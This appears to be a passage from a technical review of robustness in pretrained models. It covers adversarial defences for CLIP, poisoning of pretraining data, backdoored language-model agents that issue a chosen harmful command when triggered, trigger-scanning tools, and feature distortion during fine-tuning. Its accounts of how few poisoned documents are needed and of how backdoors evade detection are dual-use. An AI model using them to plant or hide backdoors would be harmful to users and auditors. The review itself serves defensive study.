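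The "zero sacrifice" in the title holds for most averages but not for every encoder. On CIFAR-10, one encoder's clean accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.4%. Much of the benefit comes from using more encoders. In one test on animal images, combining three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and adding the fine-tuning raised it to 74.7%. An attack designed for one encoder is less effective against the other two.

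### Does a robust encoder give a robust product?

There is a good argument that a frozen encoder's robustness carries over to models built on it. Nern and colleagues' condition for stable answers implies that if an attack can move the encoder's output only slightly, every linear classifier whose scores are far enough apart is protected, including classifiers not yet built. The LLaVA results suggest that the benefit can extend to more complex products. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, on 25 images each. They succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with Robust CLIP trained at 4/255.

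The argument no longer applies once the adopter changes the encoder. Nern and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed most of the adversarial robustness of one encoder they tested. There is no comparable result for Robust CLIP or the three-encoder defence, because their developers kept the encoders frozen after adversarial fine-tuning. If training a product changes the encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying their method after that training is complete.

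Keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones isn't enough to avoid this problem, as Chopra, Halbe and colleagues show in *The Geometry of Robustness* (March 2026). They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet in several ways, including WiSE-FT, which keeps the weights near the original, and their own method, GRACE, which combines LoRA with adversarial training. The attack limit was 4/255. The middle columns give average accuracy on three shifted versions of ImageNet and on eight other datasets, and all figures are in per cent.

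| Method | ImageNet, clean | Shifted ImageNet | Other datasets | ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 63.4 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 52.5 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 24.4 |
| Robust CLIP | 47.4 | 38.5 | 44.7 | 13.9 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 25.4 |

WiSE-FT and ordinary fine-tuning had almost the same average accuracy under distribution shift, but WiSE-FT did better on renditions (63.8% against 60.9%) and on ImageNet-A (32.6% against 22.5%). WiSE-FT preserved much of what CLIP could already do, but CLIP had no adversarial robustness to preserve. GRACE gained robustness by training on attacked images, even though its weights stayed about as close to the original as WiSE-FT's.

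Robust CLIP did much worse here than in Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests, where the version trained at 4/255 lost only 4.5 points of accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The encoder here was smaller and the training schedule was different, so an adopter can't assume a defence will reduce accuracy by the same amount on another encoder.

A robust image encoder also can't protect the other parts of a product. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, along with images altered to make it comply. With alterations limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded on 24 requests with the original encoder and 15 with Robust CLIP. But LLaVA with Robust CLIP complied with 13 requests even when the image was unaltered, and a better image encoder would not prevent those responses.

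Finally, the product may seem robust only because the attack was weak. Schlarmann and colleagues put Robust CLIP trained at 2/255 into LLaVA. When they reused images made to fool the original encoder, the captions scored 115.5, as if there had been no attack. When they attacked the new system directly, with the same limit of 4/255, the captions scored 31.0.

Lei and colleagues tested their defence only with attacks made from the public encoders. Even in what they call the white-box setting, the attacker knows both public encoders but doesn't attack the complete system, which also includes a third encoder and weighting by confidence. The defence protected well against an attacker who knows only the public parts, but one who obtained the whole system might do much better. Chopra and colleagues attacked the finished models, but with only one search method, so GRACE's 25.4% is an upper limit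 on its worst-case accuracy. A tester can get closer to the true figure by attacking the complete system with several methods and lengthening each search until accuracy stops falling.

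## Poisoned pretraining data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning happens earlier than an adversarial image attack, which starts from a finished encoder. The attacker adds material to the training set so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. This can create a backdoor, which ordinary tests miss because they don't contain its trigger.

A backdoor resembles a shortcut, because the model responds to a feature unrelated to the task. The yellow square that Salman and colleagues added to dog pictures would have been a backdoor if an attacker had put it there. But shortcuts such as surgical ink get into the data by accident, and a tester who looks through the data has a fair chance of noticing them, whereas an attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

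A program that searches for backdoor triggers may instead find adversarial inputs, which exploit mistakes that a model makes without any tampering. Clean models have many such inputs, so finding one does not show that the model has a backdoor.

### How poison gets into a pretraining set

Most pretraining text for language models comes from the web. There is far too much of it for people to read, so programs download the pages, extract the text, and filter out most of it.

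Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would survive this process. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then put test comments into saved copies of such pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that were left. Multiplying the three gives

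*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013*

or about 0.13% of pages. That is more than the share of documents that come from Wikipedia in Dolma 3, an open pretraining set (0.067%). Advertisements don't get in this way, because Common Crawl saves each page before the ads load. The estimate is rough. Some sites would block automated comments, and the filters were those of a single open dataset, so a company with its own crawler could get a different figure.

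Graf and colleagues also describe two routes from earlier work: editing Wikipedia and buying expired web addresses. Buying addresses affects datasets that consist of links instead of files, such as LAION and other large image collections. Anyone who downloads the images later gets whatever the new owner of the address has put there.

Poisoned pretraining data may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text containing a trace of material that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. With 0.1% poison, their largest base model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell less, from 18.6 to 7.4 points. Backdoors, however, don't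 always fade in the same way.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the percentage

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

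The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

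One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. The pattern also held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across different poisoning rates, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

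These experiments don't establish that 250 documents can compromise a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. When they kept training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also leave open whether inserting more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, would take more documents.

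### A backdoor that emerged during clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the finished model, an agent that operates a computer through commands, issue a harmful command that the attacker had chosen.

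Post-training used only clean data. It began with instruction tuning, continued with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

They tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger comes up naturally in the target's own work, so the attacker has nothing more to do after the poisoning. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure is an average over three training runs, using the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

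| Trigger and model size | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare, 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare, 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare, 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary, 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary, 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary, 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

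The headline result, 92.7% in the last row, is the success rate for 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

In five of the six rows, the base model issued the command on 8% of prompts or fewer, even though the testers used the right trigger. The 4B model with the ordinary trigger averaged 30.2%, but its three runs varied widely. One reached 85.0% and another 1.3%, which puts the third at about 4%. So the backdoor was sometimes easy to see before post-training, at least to someone who knew the trigger.

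Hu and colleagues attribute the low figures to the test prompts, which used the finished agent's chat format. A base model hasn't learned that format. Instruction tuning taught it, and the backdoor appeared at the same time. The two later stages barely changed the backdoor. A clean result on a base model therefore doesn't show that the adapted model will be clean, because the base model may not yet be capable of the behavior the tester is looking for.

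Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4B base models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Clean post-training removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models but not here. The effect may have persisted here partly because clean data rarely contain the trigger, so, as with the yellow squares, nothing in them corrects the model's response to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the poison's format also mattered. With the ordinary trigger, poison written as imitation chat transcripts reached only 3.2% in Hu and colleagues' finished 4B agent, compared with 92.7% for poison in ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of questions and answers, which are closer to the transcripts,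 so its format may help explain why post-training removed more of the effect. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in several other ways.

Neither study shows that 250 documents can take over an agent. The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment came to about 500,000 documents. Their smallest test used 2,500 documents, with slightly more tokens in total than Souly and colleagues' 250, and the finished 4B agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, which was the weaker of the two. It is unknown how the ordinary trigger would perform with so few documents.

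Success rose with model size for both triggers, which is worrying because commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable but couldn't afford to check. The experiments also left out the phase of training on high-quality text that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training. All the backdoors involved a fixed command, so the experiments don't show whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever code the agent is writing.

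### Looking for poison in the data

The developer can try to keep poison out by tracking data provenance, meaning where each document came from and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. Each of these measures makes an attack harder. But if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, even a good filter may not prevent it. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 95% of them, 250 still get through.

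Poison in ordinary prose is also hard for a filter to recognise. Graf and colleagues tried rewriting the data with a language model, which removed gibberish and similar material but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

Reading a random sample of the documents is even less likely to work. Suppose that a pretraining set contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that auditors read 100,000 at random. They read one document in 1,000, so each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of escaping, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is

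*1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22*

The auditors have about a 22% chance of seeing any poison, and they would have to read about 1.2 million documents to raise that chance to 95%. Both figures assume that they recognise poison whenever they see it. If they miss half of it, the 22% falls to about 12%.

The sample auditors need also grows with the dataset, even though the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may not. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, auditors would have to sample about 12 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling is much better at finding common problems. If 0.1% of 100 million documents were poisoned, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, and the auditors would only have to recognise one.

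### Searching the model for triggers

An adopter usually can't see the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. The most practical recent tool is a scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poison:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the output may be memorised training data.
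2. Collect the fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from its normal answer.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

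The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. In some of the 6 misses, the trigger wasn't in the list of fragments, and in others it wasn't among the ten best candidates. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner with a 10% false alarm rate would also flag none about a quarter of the time.

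Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and is untested on models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

The memorisation the scanner relies on may also be weaker in other models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 free generations from a different backdoored model was related to the backdoor. This tested the premise, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's result of 36 out of 41 won't hold for every kind of backdoor.

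Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, ran a broader test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their tester knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Knowing the behaviour is a considerable advantage. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that searching for a backdoor is hopeless without it, because models contain countless harmless rules of the same form. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish also changes the output whenever it appears.

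Hughes and colleagues got the best results with a simple method, attaching each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It ranked lower in the other 11, sometimes because the backdoor was weak, and in one case it came 345th.

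Even these results overstate how well a tester would do in practice, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. A tester could cover every one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary. This quickly becomes impossible for longer triggers, since a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens already makes 576 million ordered pairs.

Gradient-based methods that build a trigger step by step never found the real one. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. On one model, 97% of random tokens produced the harmful behaviour, so the real trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to break is suspicious in itself, and an adopter would have good reason to reject it anyway.

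They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10 points compared with a clean model fine-tuned the same way. They recommend watching for such shifts. But the tester in their scenario has no clean model to compare with, and Hu and colleagues saw no such shifts in their poisoned models on the benchmarks they used.

A tester who has a clean copy of the model can compare the suspect version with it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored versions of one 4-billion-parameter model with the original. Their best method listed a word that named the hidden behaviour among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings. Scoring the method this way requires knowing that word in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't. An attacker who expected the comparison could also hide the backdoor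 from some of the methods, and no method withstood both evasions the researchers tried.

This comparison is of little use against poisoned pretraining, because the base model already contains the backdoor. The other detection results may not carry over well either, since the Bullwinkel and Hughes teams both planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most of the *ToxScreen* models, a hundred times the share in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of earlier detectors depended heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner also starts from a chat marker, which a base model may never have learned, so a tester would have to adapt the method or the model first.

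### What a trial adaptation can catch

Hu and colleagues' results are a good reason to test after a trial adaptation as well as before. In their experiments, clean instruction tuning turned a mostly invisible backdoor into one that worked on most prompts. A developer could briefly instruction-tune a base model and run the trigger search on the tuned model.

The trial still can't reveal a backdoor unless the tests include its trigger. The adopter may have an advantage over the developer here, because an ordinary trigger is meant to appear in the target's daily work. An organisation that tests a trial copy on its own realistic tasks could therefore set off the backdoor by chance. It should run these tests where the copy can't cause any damage, and log every command. Varied tasks are more useful than repeated attempts at a few. With the rare trigger, the finished 4B agents issued the harmful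 command in 1.8% of single attempts. If every prompt were equally susceptible, roughly 40% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the failures were concentrated on a minority of prompts.

A model that shows no hidden behaviour after fine-tuning on one dataset may still show it after fine-tuning on another. *All-in-One* (2026) found that fine-tuning a tampered model on one harmless dataset activated its hidden behaviour, while fine-tuning on another mostly did not.

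Since all these checks miss some backdoors, Hu and colleagues think it more practical to watch what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a harmful command before it can do harm, and the system around it can block risky commands or ask a person to approve them. Another option is to flag suspicious inputs as they arrive. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that older detectors of this kind did little better than chance on a backdoor designed to evade them, while its own method was nearly perfect. But the method's developers chose the test backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the method might choose different ones.

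## How adaptation changes accuracy under shift

Clean post-training can bring out a backdoor that was almost invisible in the base model. Adaptation can also change how accurate a model is on ordinary shifted data, although adopters often assume otherwise. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The base model is robust to the shift.
2. Adaptation starts from the base model's weights.
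3. Therefore the adapted model is robust to the shift.

A robust base model doesn't guarantee a robust adapted model, because training can move the weights far from where they started. To infer that the adapted model is robust, we must also assume that adaptation preserves the features that made the base model robust. Linear probing preserves them because it freezes the encoder, although the new classifier may still use them badly. Full fine-tuning may not preserve them.

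### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained how the extra premise can fail even when the features are perfect and the training labels are correct. Their theory covers linear networks with two layers, and a model with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the right answer is always *x₁ + x₂*, and the model computes

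*v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)*

Here *b₁* and *b₂* are the encoder, and *v* is the head, the classifier on top of it. Pretraining has produced the ideal features, *b₁ = b₂ = 1*. But in the adopter's training data, *x₂* is always 0.

Linear probing adjusts only *v*. The training data require *v·b₁ = 1*, so it finds *v = 1*. The model is then right for every input, including inputs where *x₂* isn't 0.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all three numbers, and the head usually starts at a random value, say *v = 0.2*. The gradient for *b₂* contains *x₂* as a factor, so *b₂* never moves. For a training example with *x₁ = 1*, squared error and very small steps, the other two change at these rates:

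*rate of v = 2(1 − vb₁)·b₁*

*rate of b₁ = 2(1 − vb₁)·v*

The first rate times *v* equals the second rate times *b₁*, so *v²* and *b₁²* grow by equal amounts and *v² − b₁²* stays at its starting value, 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training ends when *v·b₁ = 1*. The only positive solution to these two equations is *v = 0.793* and *b₁ = 1.261*.

The fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly, since 0.793 × 1.261 = 1, but it predicts *v·b₂* = 0.793 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would never reveal this error. Fine-tuning stretched one feature and left the other unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

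Stopping earlier would increase the error here, because the prediction for (0, 1) is *v*, which climbs from 0.2 to 0.793 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues proved a similar result for larger linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new data vary in directions missing from the training data, a model fine-tuned from a random head has some error on the new data throughout training.

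Their remedy is to run linear probing first, then start full fine-tuning from the resulting head. In the example, that head is *v = 1*, the training error is already zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning can still improve them, but they don't have to change as much when the head is already good.

They tested the three methods on ten shifts, using image encoders pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo, a contrastive method that needs no captions. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

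| Training data and test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketches; photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America; of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10; STL10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
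| Average on in-distribution tests | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on all of the ten shifts except the two close imitations, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point on the shifted test data, which an adopter couldn't do, raised full fine-tuning's average only to 61.3%.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracies. In the two-input model, fine-tuning doesn't move the unseen feature. In a real network trained to classify animals, it moved the features of in-distribution images only about 13% further than those of shifted images. Probing before fine-tuning cut both movements by more than 90%. Probing first may therefore work mainly because it makes features move less, regardless of direction.

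### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had already proposed a simpler repair, called WiSE-FT. The adopter fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with the original ones:

*θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁*

The original weights are *θ₀*, the fine-tuned weights are *θ₁*, and *α* is usually 0.5. The result is a single model, so it costs no more to run. With a large CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, the accuracies were:

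| Model | ImageNet | Average of five natural shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| New linear classifier only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, *α* = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning reduced accuracy under shift by 4.8 points. The averaged model was more accurate on both measures than either of the models it combined.

Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one. Wortsman and colleagues explain part of the gain by studying the case where only the linear classifier changes, where averaging weights is the same as averaging scores. The original model tended to be more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned one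 on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the averaged model therefore tended to agree with the one better suited to the image.

They also found that ordinary validation is unreliable for choosing training settings. Two learning rates gave accuracies that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. An adopter who checks only in-distribution accuracy during a trial adaptation could pick the less robust one without noticing.

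Weight averaging was still close to the best method in 2026, at least for ImageNet, but it relies on an original model that already does the task reasonably well. On iWildCam, a dataset of animals photographed by automatic cameras, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored only 11.0 out of 100 under shift without fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised this to 35.6, while weight averaging with WiSE-FT reached 30.8 with an equal mix of the original and fine-tuned models and 33.1 with the best mix (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*). Wortsman and colleagues had reported that WiSE-FT beat full fine-tuning by 6.2 points on the same dataset with a larger CLIP model, so the benefit also depends on the encoder or the training.

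### How many features survive

Morelli and colleagues tested the extra premise more directly by counting features before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a short list of active features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as a ladder or red paint. They trained the autoencoder on the original CLIP encoder, then applied it to fine-tuned versions. The last column averages four natural shifts.

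| Method | Original features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, zero-shot | 100% | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19% | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 43% | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Penalty on moving the embedding | 67% | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT, the paper's own method, discourages the encoder from activating features that the original encoder didn't use for the same image. The simpler method in the row above penalizes the squared distance between the old and new embeddings, and did nearly as well.

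Full fine-tuning alters the features, yet average accuracy under shift hardly changed, although it fell 6.4 points on renditions and rose 9.8 on ImageNet-V2. The three protective methods kept between 43% and 78% of the features, but their accuracy under shift differed by at most 0.2 points. Counting surviving features is therefore a poor substitute for testing, because the count doesn't show whether the features needed for a particular shift survived.

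The 19% is also hard to interpret because the autoencoder no longer described the fine-tuned embeddings well, so features could have survived in a form it didn't detect. The embeddings did change by more than a rotation, since a separate similarity measure that ignores rotations fell from 1.00 to 0.40. The rows for full fine-tuning and WiSE-FT combine different training runs because their accuracies come from earlier papers.

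### ImageNet-RIB: when the richest pretraining loses the most

Many of these experiments use ImageNet as the downstream dataset. It has over a million images, far more than many adopters have. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025) reports much larger losses when models are fine-tuned on smaller datasets.

The benchmark uses eight datasets. Five are the natural test sets ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The others are ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, whose makers altered ImageNet's own validation pictures. The tester fine-tunes a model on one dataset, tests it on the other seven, and repeats this for each of the eight. For fine-tuning on dataset *i*, the robustness improvement is

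*RIᵢ = (1/7) × the sum, over the other datasets j, of (accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on j before)*

Relative robustness is the change in a model's accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over seven test sets. The model's overall score is the mean of eight such values. For example, fully fine-tuning an ImageNet model on the renditions in ImageNet-R raised its accuracy by 18.7 points on sketches and 12.3 on drawings but lowered it by 7.2 on ImageNet-V2. The average change over all seven test sets was +2.8 points.

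The table gives overall scores, in points, for vision transformers of one size (ViT-B/16):

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million | LAION-2B, 2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT, equal weights | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
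| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model had the highest average accuracy of the four, at about 60%. Full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy to the low twenties, well below that of the model pretrained only on ImageNet, which stayed slightly above 40%. Someone who chose the encoder that was most robust before adaptation would have had one of the least robust models afterward.

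Linear probing before fine-tuning barely helped the two web-trained models, although it worked well in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. WiSE-FT did much better with 90% of the weight on the original LAION-2B model, losing only 2.4 points, but Hwang and colleagues used the test results to find that mix. Linear probing alone preserved the web-trained models' robustness best but usually did worse on the dataset used for adaptation.

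All the models in the table were trained on ImageNet before the experiment so that they could share a classifier. The benchmark therefore measures a second round of fine-tuning for the web-trained encoders. When Hwang and colleagues skipped the ImageNet step and used CLIP's zero-shot classifier, full fine-tuning still cut the LAION-2B model's average from 53.5% to 16.1%. The average for a model pretrained on a 400-million-image version of LAION fell less, from 50.2% to 19.0%.

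Hwang and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs also lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on renditions by 32.5 points, so fine-tuning on unusual image styles was not the cause. Robust models have more accuracy to lose, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the ImageNet-21K model started nearly as high as the web-trained models and lost only 5.5 points.

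The size of the downstream dataset seemed to matter most. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B encoder on subsets of ImageNet's training images, accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images collapsed with few images per category and was much higher with more. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding that CLIP lost only 4.8 points after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, although their training settings also differed. Hwang and colleagues trained every model in their main experiments for ten epochs at the same learning rate, which may have suited the web-trained encoders badly. They report that the collapse on small datasets persisted when they varied both settings, but they don't know why large-scale pretraining makes it worse.

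The benchmark's positive scores are inflated to some extent because its datasets overlap. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images, and the three altered datasets come from the same validation images. Fine-tuning an ImageNet model on ImageNet-C raised its accuracy on cartoons from 66.2% to 92.2%, largely because it had already been trained on the same images in another form. This overlap can't explain the large losses, which would probably be larger without it.

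Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the distance between ImageNet and a natural downstream dataset, measured in an encoder's feature space, could predict how much accuracy a model loses in fine-tuning. Greater distance correlated with lower ImageNet accuracy after full fine-tuning, with coefficients from −0.64 to −0.77 across four models. The distance didn't consistently predict accuracy on the shifted datasets, so adopters can use it to anticipate forgetting but still need to test the model under shift.

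### Are smaller changes to the weights safer?

ImageNet-RIB seems to support the common rule of thumb that changing a model less preserves more of its robustness. Linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged, and LoRA, which adds relatively few trainable weights, both lost far less robustness than full fine-tuning. But *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA suffered nearly twice the degradation of full fine-tuning in MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two models that outline structures in medical images.

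Intersection over union (IoU) measures the quality of a predicted outline as the area it shares with the correct outline, divided by the total area that either covers. The test images were altered with 19 kinds of perturbation, such as noise, motion blur and the light reflections common in endoscopy. These perturbations lowered IoU by an average of 0.025 in the fully fine-tuned model, 0.029 in the model where only the decoder, which draws the outline from the embedding, was trained, and 0.048 in the model adapted with LoRA.

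Most of the difference came from one model. For perturbations that apply to any kind of image, the average drops were:

| Method | MedSAM | SAM-Med2D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Decoder only | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| LoRA | 0.025 | 0.051 |

The LoRA models were also worse on clean images. On polyps, SAM-Med2D scored 0.628 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning. So LoRA may have learned the task less well in these experiments. Every method used the same learning rate, which can put one of them at a disadvantage. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a text-classification task, and the results were inconclusive about whether the two were equivalent until each had its own learning rate. LoRA then scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. That experiment didn't test a shift, but it shows that a comparison of methods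 can depend on the settings used.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. ImageNet-RIB compares a model before and after fine-tuning, on datasets it wasn't fine-tuned on. *MedFM-Robust* compares an adapted model's performance on clean and damaged images from its own task, with no unadapted model as a baseline. A model can lose the ability to recognise sketches while becoming very reliable at outlining slightly blurred polyps. An adopter whose product will only process polyp images might reasonably prefer full fine-tuning.

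Cui and colleagues conclude more broadly that fine-tuning improves performance on a task at the expense of robustness. Their evidence comes partly from medical models that answer questions about images. MedGemma, which they had adapted with LoRA to locate structures, fell from 65.4% to 22.3% on altered images, while untuned models' captions hardly changed. But locating a structure precisely may be more sensitive to noise than writing a caption, regardless of how the model was trained. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an untuned model, also lost 36.1 points when answering questions about altered images.

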